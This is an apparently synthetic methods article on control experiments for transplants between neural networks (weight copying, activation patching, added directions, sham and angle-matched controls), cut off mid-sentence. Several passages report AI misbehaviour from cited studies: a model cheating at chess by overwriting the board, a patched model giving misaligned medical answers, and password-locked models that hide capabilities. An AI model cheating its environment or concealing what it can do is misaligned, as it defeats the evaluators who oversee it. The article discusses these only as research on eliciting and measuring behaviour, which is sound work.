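# Control experiments for transplants between neural networks: does the transplanted component carry a behaviour or trigger it?

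## What a successful transplant shows and what it leaves open

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines it with stored numbers called weights, and passes a new list, called activations, to the next layer. The activations change with each input, but the weights stay the same once training has set them. Most networks in this field are transformers, the design behind large language models. A transformer's layers contain attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to later ones, and feed-forward neurons, which work on one word position at a time. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which all later layers read.

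A transplant experiment takes part of one network, the donor, and puts it into another, the recipient. The two are usually a base model, trained only to predict text, and a copy of it that has been trained further (fine-tuned) for some purpose. The donor shows a behaviour that the recipient does not, such as solving algebra problems or answering in German. If the recipient shows the behaviour after the transplant, the part may have carried it over, or it may have triggered an ability the recipient already had. A higher score after the transplant is consistent with both explanations. Distinguishing them requires control experiments, and the choice of controls depends first on what kind of part was transplanted.

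### Weights, activations and added directions

The most literal transplant copies weights. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) copied whole layers, and *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues, 2023) copied scattered parameters amounting to about 0.01% of a model. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), a preprint on small Pythia models, copied a single attention head. Early in training, these models complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with John, the wrong name. Late in training they score Mary higher, partly because one head lowers the score of the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin put that head's mature weights into the early model and changed nothing else. The early model still computed its own activations, so the transplant carried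 over the head's rule for turning inputs into outputs but nothing the late model had computed for the particular sentence.

In activation patching between two models, the donor and recipient process the same input, the experimenter replaces the recipient's activations at some place with the donor's, and the recipient finishes the computation. The technique was first used on one model with two inputs, and Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that its results can change with the choice of metric and corrupted input. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) uses the two-model version on a base model and a version tuned on human preferences. It swaps one layer's activations at a time and treats the resulting change as that layer's causal contribution to aligned behaviour.

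An activation patch can show that the information at some place in the network is enough for the rest of the recipient to produce the behaviour, but not that the patched part computes anything. The activations after layer 12, for example, are the product of layers 1 to 12, and layer 12 itself may have contributed nothing. In a standard transformer, overwriting the whole residual stream at that point, at every word position, gives exactly the output of a network with the donor's first twelve layers and the recipient's remaining ones. If the patch is at the last layer and the two models share an output layer, the recipient predicts the same next word as the donor, whatever the behaviour and wherever the donor computed it.

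The smallest transplant is a direction, a list of numbers that the experimenter adds to the recipient's activations as it runs. It is often the average difference between two sets of donor activations. Because a fixed direction is the same for every prompt, the recipient must do any prompt-specific work that follows. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found that a direction extracted from a base model was about as effective as one extracted from its reasoning-tuned version at making the reasoning-tuned version backtrack (drop a line of thought and try another). Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

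### Weight Patching: where a change sits and where it passes through

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, ran weight copying and activation patching side by side on the same models. Their paper is a preprint submitted to the IEEE. The main experiments use base and instruction-tuned Llama models of 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters and six formatting instructions, such as writing the whole answer in capital letters. For a component c, which is one attention head or one neuron, the patched model takes each parameter p by the rule

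new[p] = tuned[p] if p belongs to c, and base[p] otherwise.

Transplanting a neuron means copying the weights that determine when it fires and the weights through which it writes to the residual stream. For a head, Sun and colleagues copy only the query and output weights, because in some of the models several heads share the remaining weights, and copying those would also alter the other heads.

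They do not read success off the generated text at this stage. They average the difference between the tuned model's activations with the instruction and without it, which gives a direction they call the anchor. Write s for the similarity between a model's activations and that anchor on a given prompt. The restoration score of a component is

E(c) = average over prompts of [s(patched) − s(base)] / [s(tuned) − s(base)].

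A score of 0 means that copying the weights had no effect, and a score of 1 means that this one component closed the whole gap. Sun and colleagues also compute the score using the component's tuned activation instead of its tuned weights.

On the capital-letters task in the 3-billion-parameter model, heads in the middle layers scored highly under activation patching, while neurons in the early layers scored highly under weight copying. Removing a few of the high-scoring heads sharply damaged performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little. Removing the early neurons did more damage, and restoring them recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons are candidate source components, whose own weights hold the change that training made, while the middle heads aggregate the signal and route it to later components that turn it into text. A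 routing head scores well under activation patching because the donor's activation already contains the signal.

Even a source component in this sense may not carry the behaviour. Sun and colleagues checked their anchor by adding it to the base model as a direction, which restored part of the missing instruction-following. If adding one direction makes a base model write in capitals, the model was already able to do so, and the copied neurons may only supply that direction. Their score also measures closeness to an internal direction, on six tasks they chose because the anchor was reliable there.

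### The recovery fraction

The same arithmetic, applied to performance, gives the number that transplant studies most often report. The recovery fraction is the share of the gap between donor and recipient that the transplant closes:

R = (transplanted recipient − recipient) / (donor − recipient).

If the recipient scores 20%, the donor 80% and the transplanted recipient 65%, then R = 45/60 = 0.75. In the experiment on names, Dahiya and Blondin measured the model's preference for the correct name over the repeated one as the difference between their raw output scores. For the 160-million-parameter model, this difference was −0.753 before the transplant, +0.849 after it and +3.790 in the donor, so R = 1.602/4.543, or 35.3%. R was 67.9% for the 410-million-parameter model and 40.5% for the 1-billion-parameter model.

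R depends on how the behaviour is measured. In the same 160-million-parameter model, the share of sentences on which the correct name scored higher rose from 0.317 to 0.687, so R would be 54% by that measure even if the donor got every sentence right. R is also unstable when the gap in its denominator is small, and it can fall below 0 or rise above 1. An average of per-prompt ratios, like the score in *Weight Patching*, is more vulnerable to this than a ratio of averages, because one prompt on which the two models barely differ can dominate it.

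Some papers instead report the score after the transplant as a share of the donor's score, which makes the transplant look more successful. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) patched a fine-tuned model's activations into its base model and raised accuracy from 36.3% to as much as 73.0%. The paper's claim to recover 91–94% of performance is relative to the fine-tuned model's total accuracy, so it includes the 36.3% that the base model scored without the transplant. Panigrahi and colleagues' figure of over 95% for their sparse grafts is also a share of the total. In the example with 20%, 65% and 80%, the transplant would score 81% on this measure, and an unmodified recipient would score 25%.

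### Carrier, trigger or both

A high R is consistent with three readings. On the carrier reading, the content of the transplanted part determines the behaviour, so different content would make the recipient behave differently. On the trigger reading, the part switches on a latent capacity, which is something the recipient can do under some prompt, with more attempts or after a small intervention, but does not do by default. In the mixed case, the part supplies some of the computation and the recipient supplies the rest.

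A hypothetical example shows why we can't use R to choose among them. A donor network answers 90% of three-digit multiplication problems correctly, and a recipient answers 10%. Copying one donor layer into the recipient raises its score to 70%.

| Reading | What the copied layer does | What the recipient's own layers do | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Computes the product | Pass the digits on and print them | (70 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.75 |
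| Trigger | Suppresses a habit of guessing a round number | Multiply, as they always could | (70 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.75 |
| Mixed | Computes the partial products | Add the partial products together | (70 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.75 |

The formula takes in three scores, and the three scores are identical in every row.

Published results also leave open whether a transplant carries a behaviour or triggers it. In *KV-Cache Patching*, a preprint on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, Loos and Eberle (2026) patched the stored activations that a transformer uses to process earlier tokens in context. Patching these from a fine-tuned model into its base model transferred conventions, such as answering in German, and to a substantial degree dispositions. One donor, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The base model gave none, and the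 patched base model gave them 4.8% of the time, two-thirds of the donor's rate (R = 0.67). Skills such as extracting records in a fixed data format mostly did not transfer. Loos and Eberle suggest that the patched activations switch on behaviour the base model can already express, which is the trigger reading. They also found a mixed case in one model family, where a patch that left out the last token of the prompt produced misalignment only when combined with the donor's weights.

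Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues reach a similar interpretation using added directions in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025; ICML 2026 proceedings). They trained a few directions in a base model, one for each type of reasoning step, and used a reasoning model running alongside it, the donor, to select which direction to apply and when. On mathematics problems, the combination recovered about 76% of the gap between base model and donor when the donor had learned to reason by reinforcement learning (practice against a reward). With donors trained to imitate another model's reasoning, it recovered about 11%, or between 8 and 9% excluding a donor that had both kinds of training. On grade-school problems, one 32-billion-parameter base model rose from 69.5% to 95.5% with a reinforcement-trained donor that scored 97.2%, but only from 69.4% to 78.4% with an imitation-trained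 donor that scored 97.6%.

Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. They point out that 5 to 15 directions, active on some 5–12% of words, contain too little information to encode the answers. This is a good argument that the directions don't carry solutions. But knowing when to check a step or change course is part of being able to solve a problem. The recipient supplied the steps and the donor determined their timing throughout, so a strict verdict would be mixed. The low figure for imitation-trained donors is weaker evidence still, because the paper concedes that the search for directions may simply have failed there.

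### Localized is not the same as carried

Localizing a behaviour means finding a place where an intervention changes it. A component carries the behaviour if its contents determine what the model does. The middle heads in *Weight Patching* meet the standard for localization but not for carrying the behaviour.

Another experiment by Dahiya and Blondin, this time within one model, separates the two claims. They overwrote the early model's activations at the second mention of the repeated name with activations from a sentence that had a different name there. The preference score rose by 0.953, enough to reverse the average preference. When they instead overwrote the same activations with random numbers of the same overall size, the score rose by 0.920. The effect therefore depended heavily on where they overwrote the activations and hardly at all on the imported content. *Necessary, Decodable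 and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) ranks such evidence about attention heads in four levels, where reaching one does not guarantee reaching the next. From lowest to highest, they are: removing the head does damage, information can be read from it, restoring its own activation brings recovery, and its activation can redirect a different prompt towards the source prompt's operation.

No component carries a behaviour alone. A copied layer reads inputs prepared by the recipient's earlier layers, and its output has an effect only if later layers can use it. The parts of the recipient that support the behaviour may be few or spread across the whole network, and this support can fail for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) placed single blocks (layers) from a model trained on stories into models trained on code, and almost nothing changed. Of 360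 comparisons in which the new part came before the point of measurement, two showed a difference after statistical correction, in opposite directions. The paper does not conclude that single blocks carry nothing, because the recipient's coordinates and normalization statistics do not match those of the transplanted block. Some experimenters train an adapter to translate between donor and recipient, but the adapter can learn part of the task itself and become another possible source of the behaviour.

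The useful question is then how much of the behaviour depends on the content of the transplant and how much depends on the recipient's support. Each of the following controls tests part of that question.

| Control | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Measuring the recipient's latent capacity | Can the recipient produce the behaviour with no transplant, given a better prompt, more attempts or a small nudge? |
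| Sham transplant | Does any disturbance of the same size in the same place give the same gain? |
| Random subspace or direction | Does the gain depend on these directions, or would randomly chosen ones do? |
| Negative donor | Does the gain require a donor that has the behaviour? |
| Donor-specific signature | Does the recipient perform the task with this donor's peculiarities? |
| Varying the dose | How does the gain change with the amount transplanted? |
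| Ablating the recipient's circuitry | After the transplant, does the behaviour still need the parts the recipient would have used by itself? |

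## Measuring what the recipient can already do

A behaviour should not be credited to a transplant if the recipient also shows it after a small change to its prompt. Measuring the recipient's latent capacity therefore comes before the other controls. This measurement requires no donor and gives a fairer baseline for the recovery fraction.

In the multiplication example, the transplant raised the recipient's score from 10% to 70%, while the donor scored 90%. Suppose the unmodified recipient reaches 55% when its prompt contains five worked examples, and the donor stays at 90% with the same prompt. Then the recipient could have gained 45 of the 60 points without the donor. The transplant recovers (70 − 55)/(90 − 55) = 0.43 of the gap when the baseline is 55%, instead of 0.75 when it is 10%.

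If the transplant is a trigger, some simple intervention should bring the unmodified recipient close to its score with the transplant, and combining the two should add little. If the transplant is a carrier, the recipient should stay near its baseline under every simple intervention. Neither result is decisive. Two versions of a model can reach the same score in different ways, so the experimenter should check whether they solve the same problems. And if the recipient stays at its baseline, an untested intervention might still raise its score.

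A weak intervention that produces the behaviour is better evidence of what the recipient can already do than a strong one, because a strong intervention can supply part of the behaviour itself.

### Prompts and decoding

The simplest interventions change the recipient's input and how the experimenter picks its output. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Switching between them can affect the recipient's score as much as a transplant does. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, reports average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 11.7% with sampling and 21.5% with greedy decoding. Reinforcement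 learning on all its weights raised the sampled score to 26.4%, so greedy decoding alone produced a gain two-thirds as large.

A prompt search should vary the wording of the instruction and the number of worked examples. The experimenter should choose the best prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another, because the best of many prompts will score well partly by luck.

Prompts may also achieve very little. In the preprint *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) asked a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model how often a given letter occurs in a list of 11 to 13 words. The model was right 27.3% of the time. The best of six instructions raised its accuracy to 29.8%, and worked examples lowered it. But all six instructions told the model to reply with only the number, so the experiment shows little about what it could do if it spelled the words out first.

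### Many attempts per question

A recipient that usually fails may still succeed now and then. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a question is correct. To estimate it, the experimenter draws n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and counts the c correct ones. A random subset of k attempts misses all the correct ones with probability C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate for one question is therefore

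pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its questions. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives values that are too low on average.

The same formula works for behaviours other than correct answers. Dubiński and colleagues put a 27-billion-parameter model in a chess environment where it could beat the engine only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board. The unmodified model tried to cheat in 7 of 64 episodes (10.9%). With n = 64, c = 7 and k = 20, the formula estimates a 0.94 probability of at least one attempt in 20 episodes. A transplant that made this model cheat every time would only have made it do more often something it could already do.

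Guessing inflates pass@k when there are few possible answers. In the letter-counting task the answer is always between 0 and 10, so a program that guesses at random has a pass@10 of 1 − (10/11)^10, or 61%. The experimenter should compute the guessing program's score at the same k as the recipient's and use it as the baseline. The experimenter should also measure the donor's pass@k. If donor and recipient differ greatly at k = 1 but hardly at all at k = 100, the donor's training mainly made the right answers more frequent.

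Observing no successes doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. If 100 attempts at a question all fail, the true rate could still be about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), and at that rate another 100 attempts would include at least one success about 95% of the time.

### Fine-tuning on a few examples

The next step is to train the recipient briefly on the task and plot its score on new questions after 0, 1, 4, 16 and 64 examples. A dozen examples can't teach a complicated skill, so a large jump by that point suggests that the recipient already had most of the skill. Venhoff and colleagues cite work in which training on one carefully chosen example markedly improved a model's reasoning. However, the number of examples can understate the amount of training, since in reinforcement learning the model attempts each example many times, and even uninformative rewards can raise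 scores.

For comparison, the experimenter needs a task that is certainly new to the model. Dubiński and colleagues built one from a small random network that turns four integers into four others. Their 35-billion-parameter model needed 50,000 examples, each seen five times, before its predictions explained more than 90% of the variance in the outputs.

Some of the early gain on any task comes from learning the answer format. The untrained model replied to this task with four integers on only 3 of 3,000 inputs. A copy trained further on unrelated text, written by the model that had learned the task, replied with four integers every time, but its predictions explained none of the variance. This change in format would be missed if only correct answers were counted, and would look like skill at the task if only valid replies were counted. Training on correctly formatted examples with shuffled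 answers shows how much of the learning curve comes from the format.

### Training one constant vector

The strongest of these tests freezes all the recipient's weights and trains a single added constant vector, v, to improve performance on the task.

The capacity argument is that if adding a fixed vector v is enough to produce the behaviour, the recipient must do nearly all the computing. Because v is the same for every prompt, any prompt-specific work is left to the recipient. The vector also holds only a few thousand numbers, while the recipient has billions of parameters.

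Sinii and colleagues applied the test to mathematical reasoning. They started the vectors at zero and trained them by reinforcement learning. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts, and training favoured those that earned more than the average reward. One version had a separate vector for every layer, and another had a vector in only one layer. All the scores below use sampling.

| Model | Untrained | One vector, best layer | A vector at every layer | All weights trained |
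|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3% | 40.1% | 42.9% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.7% | 24.7% | 25.8% | 26.4% |

One vector closed 87–88% of the gap to full training, and a vector at every layer closed 96–97%. With these vectors, the original weights could therefore produce most of the improvement that reinforcement learning gave on these benchmarks.

In the Qwen model, the vector at the last layer mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". No later layer processes this vector, so it can only make some tokens more probable than others. Sinii and colleagues then added "To" to the end of each prompt instead of using the vector, and accuracy rose by 10–11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In this case, the trained vector revealed a trigger that a prompt search could have found, though few people would have thought to try it. In the Llama model, the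 corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

The same preprint contains a real transplant, in which Sinii and colleagues trained vectors at every layer of one model, the donor, and added them to a related model without further training. The figure in brackets in the table is the gain as a share of what the recipient's own vectors achieve. It is therefore a recovery fraction that uses the score with the recipient's own vectors instead of the donor's score.

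| Recipient | No vectors | Own vectors | From base | From instruct | From math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | 0.5% | 22.7% | – | 9.0% (0.38) | 7.6% (0.32) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 13.4% | 23.8% | 23.2% (0.94) | – | 16.6% (0.31) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B math | 11.3% | 34.1% | 19.5% (0.36) | 16.1% (0.21) | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 12.0% | 36.4% | – | 20.8% (0.36) | 30.0% (0.74) |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 35.8% | 38.9% | 37.5% (0.55) | – | 34.8% (−0.34) |
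| Qwen2.5-7B math | 14.3% | 42.8% | 23.4% (0.32) | 15.8% (0.05) | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 0.9% | 9.2% | – | 3.2% (0.28) | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B instruct | 3.3% | 21.8% | 17.0% (0.74) | – | – |

Most of the transplants helped, which suggests that related models respond to the same directions. However, the shares can make small changes look large. For the 7-billion-parameter instruct model, shares of 0.55 and −0.34 represent a gain of 1.7 points and a loss of 1.0, because the model's own vectors add only 3.1 points.

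The result in the last row depends on the prompt. Sinii and colleagues ran both Llama models with the same plain-text template, the fixed wording around each question. When they gave the instruct model a chat template instead, it scored 11.8% with no vectors and 11.7% with the base model's vectors. Changing the template could therefore account for 8.5 of the 13.7 points that the transplant seemed to add, and with the chat template the transplant added nothing.

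### What a constant vector can hold

The random-network task shows one limit of the capacity argument. Dubiński and colleagues were studying subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher by training on the teacher's unrelated output. The teacher had learned the random network. After the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for words in ordinary text, the student's predictions explained 38% of the variance in the network's outputs, compared with 27% for a straight-line fit. They also trained a constant vector of 2,048 numbers directly on the task, and it reached 39%.

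This network's weights are random, so nobody could have written about it before the model was trained, and the model can't have had its function as a latent capacity. Yet a constant vector produced part of that function. The vector has 2,048 numbers, more than the network's 420 parameters. At 16 bits each, the vector's numbers can hold about 4 kilobytes, or a page or two of plain text. That is far too little for the answers to thousands of mathematics problems but plenty for a short rule or a small table. The capacity argument is therefore strong only for behaviours that need a long description.

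The vector also worked on a narrower range of inputs than the student. When Dubiński and colleagues added 0.5 to every input, the vector explained 11% of the variance and the student 29%. When they wrote the same integers as English words, the vector did worse than always guessing the average, while the student still explained 16%. In letter counting, a tuned vector raised accuracy from 27.3% to 48.8%. Two students with different training set-ups reached 44.1% and 59.8%. On lists where the letter occurred 11 to 15 times, more often than in any training example, the vector got nothing right and the stronger student got 11.1%. A vector that switched on a general ability to count should have got some of these right. This one may have partly learned which answers were common in training.

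The experimenter should test a trained vector on inputs unlike its training data. A transplant that still works on inputs where the best constant vector fails is more likely to carry at least part of the behaviour.

A constant vector can also produce behaviour that depends on the prompt. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used such a vector to make a 9-billion-parameter teacher model answer in French when the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The model could already recognise names and write French, but the vector supplied the arbitrary link between female names and French. This is possible because an added vector can change which earlier words an attention head attends to, so the vector's effect depends on the words in the prompt.

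The amount of training matters as well as the size of the vector. For the chess environment, Dubiński and colleagues found a vector of 5,120 numbers in 11 steps of trial and error, using about 1,400 episodes scored for winning and for how far the model went in cheating. The steered model cheated in nearly every episode. A model can't learn how to overwrite a chess board from a few thousand scores, so the method was already in the model. The vector for the random network needed 48,000 labelled examples seen 16 times each, which is enough to teach the network something new.

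### Mechanisms that donor and recipient share

A recipient's latent capacity can also show up as an internal mechanism that it and the donor both use. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. It studied sentences such as "The apple is in Box F", followed by a question about what one of seven boxes contains. Llama-7B answered 66% correctly, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic answered 82% correctly.

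In Llama-7B, 72 attention heads were enough to identify the object in a given box as accurately as the full model, with the output of every other head replaced by its average. The same 72 heads reached 72–73% accuracy in the arithmetic-tuned models, while random sets of heads scored about zero. Some of the heads pass on the position of the right box in the text, and others use that position to fetch the object.

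Prakash and colleagues then patched activations from the tuned models into Llama-7B. Patching the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B to the donors' level, a recovery fraction of about 1. By itself this is weak evidence about the recipient, because the output of those heads already contains the donor's answer. Patching the heads that pass on the position also gave a substantial gain, although Llama-7B still had to fetch the object itself. This is a mixed case, because the donor supplied better information to a mechanism that the recipient already had. The overlap between the circuits is also incomplete, since a separate search of the tuned models found circuits of 175 heads, roughly the original 72 plus many more. Prakash and colleagues studied one task and three tuned models, and they leave open how typical the result is.

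The directions that Venhoff and colleagues add to a base model are a looser version of the constant-vector test, because a donor running alongside chooses among several. They trained each direction to make the base model write the donor's next token at places where the two models would have written different ones. In two base models, of 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap between base model and donor. Applying directions for randomly chosen types of reasoning step reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the trained directions with random ones made both models perform worse than they did with no added direction. Steering at random positions recovered −8% of the gap in the smaller model and 28% in the larger.

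The base models therefore needed the donor's choices as well as the directions, and those choices could carry content. A choice among 15 directions contains up to 3.9 bits, so 100 choices in one solution contain up to 390 bits, many times what a three-digit answer needs. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the donor passed answers this way, but the capacity argument, which rules this out for a constant vector, doesn't rule it out here.

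With imitation-trained donors, recovery was close to zero for the two smaller base models and about 15–20% for those with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that larger base models can already perform more of the reasoning steps. Larger models also have longer vectors, which could make a working direction easier to find.

### When the search finds nothing

A test can miss a latent capacity that the recipient has. In the Qwen model, Sinii and colleagues got only about 21% from a vector at layer 23 or 24, against 35.5% at layer 22 and 38.2% at layer 25. They traced the lower scores to a normalization step at the start of layer 25, which weakened the vector's effect. Someone who tried only layers 23 and 24 would have concluded that the model had little latent capacity.

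A search is more informative if the experimenter knows that it can succeed. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes how to build a model that is known to have a hidden capability. Using weak and strong answers to the same problems, fine-tuning teaches the model to give strong answers when a password surrounds the problem and weak answers when it does not. Of the weak examples, 20% have no password and 80% have a wrong one, such as a sentence about swordfish, so the model learns to ignore most added phrases.

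To use such a model as a check, the experimenter locks a copy of the recipient on a comparable task, confirms that the password restores the strong answers, and then runs the whole series of tests without the password. If the tests miss the capacity here, their failure to find one in the real recipient is weak evidence that the capacity is absent. Even if they find it here, they may miss one in the real recipient, because a lock added by fine-tuning may be easier to undo than whatever keeps a natural capacity out of use. The locked model can also serve as the recipient in a practice transplant. It can already give the strong answers, so if a component from the unlocked donor restores them, the other controls should show that the component triggers the behaviour rather than carrying it.

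The opposite check needs a recipient that cannot have the capacity. One way to get such a recipient is to invent the task after its training ends, as with the random network. Another is to train a small recipient from scratch on data without the relevant material, as in the experiment that put blocks from a story model into code models. If a transplant produces the behaviour in such a recipient, the transplant can't have triggered a complete skill that was already there.

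Even then the recipient may contribute general abilities, so the score needs a baseline for what those abilities could achieve. Dubiński and colleagues used the straight-line fit as this baseline, and their first student clearly beat it. When they repeated the experiment with two other random networks, the students explained 21% and 25% of the variance, while the straight-line fits explained 27% and 26%.

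Leaving arithmetic out of the training data may also leave the recipient without the parts that read digits or write out a result. A transplanted component would then fail even if it carried the whole calculation. A better recipient was trained on numbers in many other uses and lacks only the operation under test.

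## Sham transplants matched for size, place and disturbance

A recipient that shows no latent capacity under any prompt or trained vector may still improve for a reason unrelated to the donor's skill, because the disturbance caused by a weight transplant can itself help. In the multiplication example, any damage to the replaced layer might stop the recipient from guessing round numbers and allow it to multiply instead. A sham transplant tests for this by disturbing the recipient in the same place and to the same degree, but without the content under test.

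Copying weights from the donor adds Δ = θ_D − θ_R to the recipient's weights, where θ_D and θ_R are the donor's and recipient's weights in the chosen part. A sham adds a different change, Δ′, that resembles Δ in some chosen respect, such as its size. If the recipient trains further after the transplant, each sham needs the same further training. Otherwise, as *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) warns, an apparent effect of the transplant may be the network's ordinary recovery from a disturbance.

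### Copying the recipient's own weights back

Before any sham transplant, the experimenter should run a self-transplant, using the code that will insert the donor's weights to insert the recipient's own weights. Δ is then zero, so the output should not change. If it does, the code has an error, such as writing to the wrong layer, transposing a matrix or rounding the weights to a lower precision.

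The weights should match exactly, and the outputs should match within a small tolerance. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes a comparable check on small networks. The code reorders hidden units in a way that should not change the function, then confirms that no raw output score has changed by 0.00001 or more on 4,096 random inputs. Large models can give slightly different scores on repeated runs, in which case the difference between two runs of the unmodified recipient is a sensible tolerance.

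Activation patches need the same check. In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, a single-author preprint on one 7-billion-parameter model, Shan (2026) ran four interventions that should do nothing. Two replaced an activation with itself, one directly and the other from a stored copy. The second also tests whether saving and loading change the activation.

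A self-transplant can't reveal that the code has failed to copy anything. To check for this, the experimenter should copy every donor weight into the recipient and confirm that the recipient then reproduces the donor's output. If the real transplant uses an adapter, the self-transplant should use one trained the same way. Any change in the self-transplant's score then comes from the adapter.

### Choosing what to match

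| Property to match | How to build the sham | Explanation excluded if the sham fails |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Copy equally many donor parameters from random places | Any donor weights in this quantity would help |
| Layer position | Change only the layers that the real transplant changes | Any disturbance at this depth would help |
| Size of weight change | Shuffle the entries of Δ within each weight matrix | Any change of this size would help |
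| Angular distance | Turn the recipient's weights by the same angle in a random direction | Any turn this large would help |
| Damage | Scale the sham until it disturbs unrelated output equally | Any equally disruptive change would help |

Parameter count is the weakest of these matches. Fine-tuning moves most parameters very little, so a random handful of donor parameters may be almost identical to the recipient's own. A sham transplant of those parameters then fails to produce the behaviour because it hardly changes the recipient.

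Depth matters because the same mismatch does more harm in some layers than in others. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) transplanted layers from slightly altered copies of a model back into the model. Transplants near the output, such as layers 20–21 of 24, failed even when the activations at the boundary were almost perfectly similar by a standard measure, because late layers turn small mismatches into large changes in the output. A sham in a late layer could fail where the same sham in a middle layer would work. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* copies equally wide blocks of donor layers elsewhere, which tests whether location matters but changes depth and content together.

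The experimenter can match the size of the change by shuffling Δ. *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing* (2026) describes a shuffle that randomly reassigns the existing weight values among the existing connections. Doing this to Δ within each matrix preserves where the changes occur and their overall length (the square root of the sum of squares). For activation patches, Shan rejected a set of measurements unless every random control had exactly the same length as the real patch in 16-bit format.

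Two changes of equal length can disturb the activations by very different amounts. Suppose Δ is an n × n matrix that responds to only one input direction and stretches it by a factor s. Shuffling Δ spreads the same total over all directions, so the sham changes an input of length 1 by only about s/√n. With n = 4,096, that is 1/64 of the change the real transplant makes to an input of the same length along that one direction. If training has tuned Δ to directions that are common in the recipient's activations, the shuffled sham disturbs those activations far too little to match the transplant.

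This is why a sham also needs to match the damage. The experimenter runs the recipient on text unrelated to the behaviour and measures how far the transplant shifts its next-word probabilities, using a measure such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ. The text must be unrelated because on task questions the improvement itself would count as disturbance. The experimenter then scales Δ′ until the sham causes the same average shift. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* uses another measure of damage, the share of previously solved problems that the recipient can still solve. A sham scaled to match the disturbance no longer matches Δ in size, so a careful experiment includes one sham matched for size and another matched for disturbance.

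### The angle-matched random direction

A list of n weights is a vector with a length and a direction. The recipient's weights are ru, where r is the length and u is a vector of length 1 that gives the direction. The donor's weights are likewise r_D u_D. The angle φ between the two vectors satisfies cos φ = u · u_D, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

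The obvious random control replaces u_D with a random unit vector v. The squares of its n entries add up to 1 and all entries have the same distribution, so u · v has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n. For a million weights the standard deviation is 0.001, which puts v within about 0.1° of a right angle to u. A fine-tuned donor might lie only 2° from the recipient. If the length stays the same, a 2° turn moves the weights by 2 sin(1°) = 0.035 of their length, and a 90° turn moves them by √2 = 1.41 of their length, about 40 times as far. The unmatched control therefore replaces the whole layer with noise, and almost any transplant would look good in comparison.

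For a fair comparison, the random vector should lie at the donor's angle. Draw a vector g with n independent normal random entries, remove the part that points along u, and rescale what remains to length 1:

w = (g − (g · u)u) / |g − (g · u)u|.

Since w is orthogonal to u, combine the two as

u′ = cos(φ) u + sin(φ) w.

The length of u′ is √(cos²φ + sin²φ) = 1, and u · u′ = cos φ, so u′ makes the same angle with the recipient as the donor does and is otherwise random. Multiplying u′ by r_D gives the sham the donor's length. The squared size of the sham's weight change is then r² + r_D² − 2·r·r_D·cos φ, the same as for the real transplant, so the sham matches the transplant in both size and angle.

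Adding random noise as long as Δ, the difference between the donor's and recipient's weights, can turn the recipient's weights by the wrong angle and make them too long. If donor and recipient have equal length and lie 60° apart, Δ is as long as the recipient's weights. Random noise is nearly orthogonal to those weights, so adding noise of that length turns them by only about 45° instead of 60° and makes them 41% too long. The error is negligible when donor and recipient are 2° apart, but it matters for networks from separate training runs. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (Truong, 2026) used angle-matched controls for such pairs, in one-layer transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

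The experimenter should compute φ separately for each weight matrix. With a single angle for the whole transplant, w spreads the change over the matrices in proportion to their parameter counts, even if training changed only one matrix.

### Sparse grafting

All the shams so far are for cases where the experimenter chose the part to transplant in advance, but often an optimizer chooses it. The sparse grafts of Panigrahi and colleagues, published at ICML 2023, are an early and well-documented example. The recipient was RoBERTa-base, a pre-trained language model, and the donors were copies fine-tuned on 13 classification tasks, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones.

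Their method looks for a mask γ, a list with a 1 for each parameter that takes the donor's value and a 0 for each that keeps the recipient's. With ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the objective is

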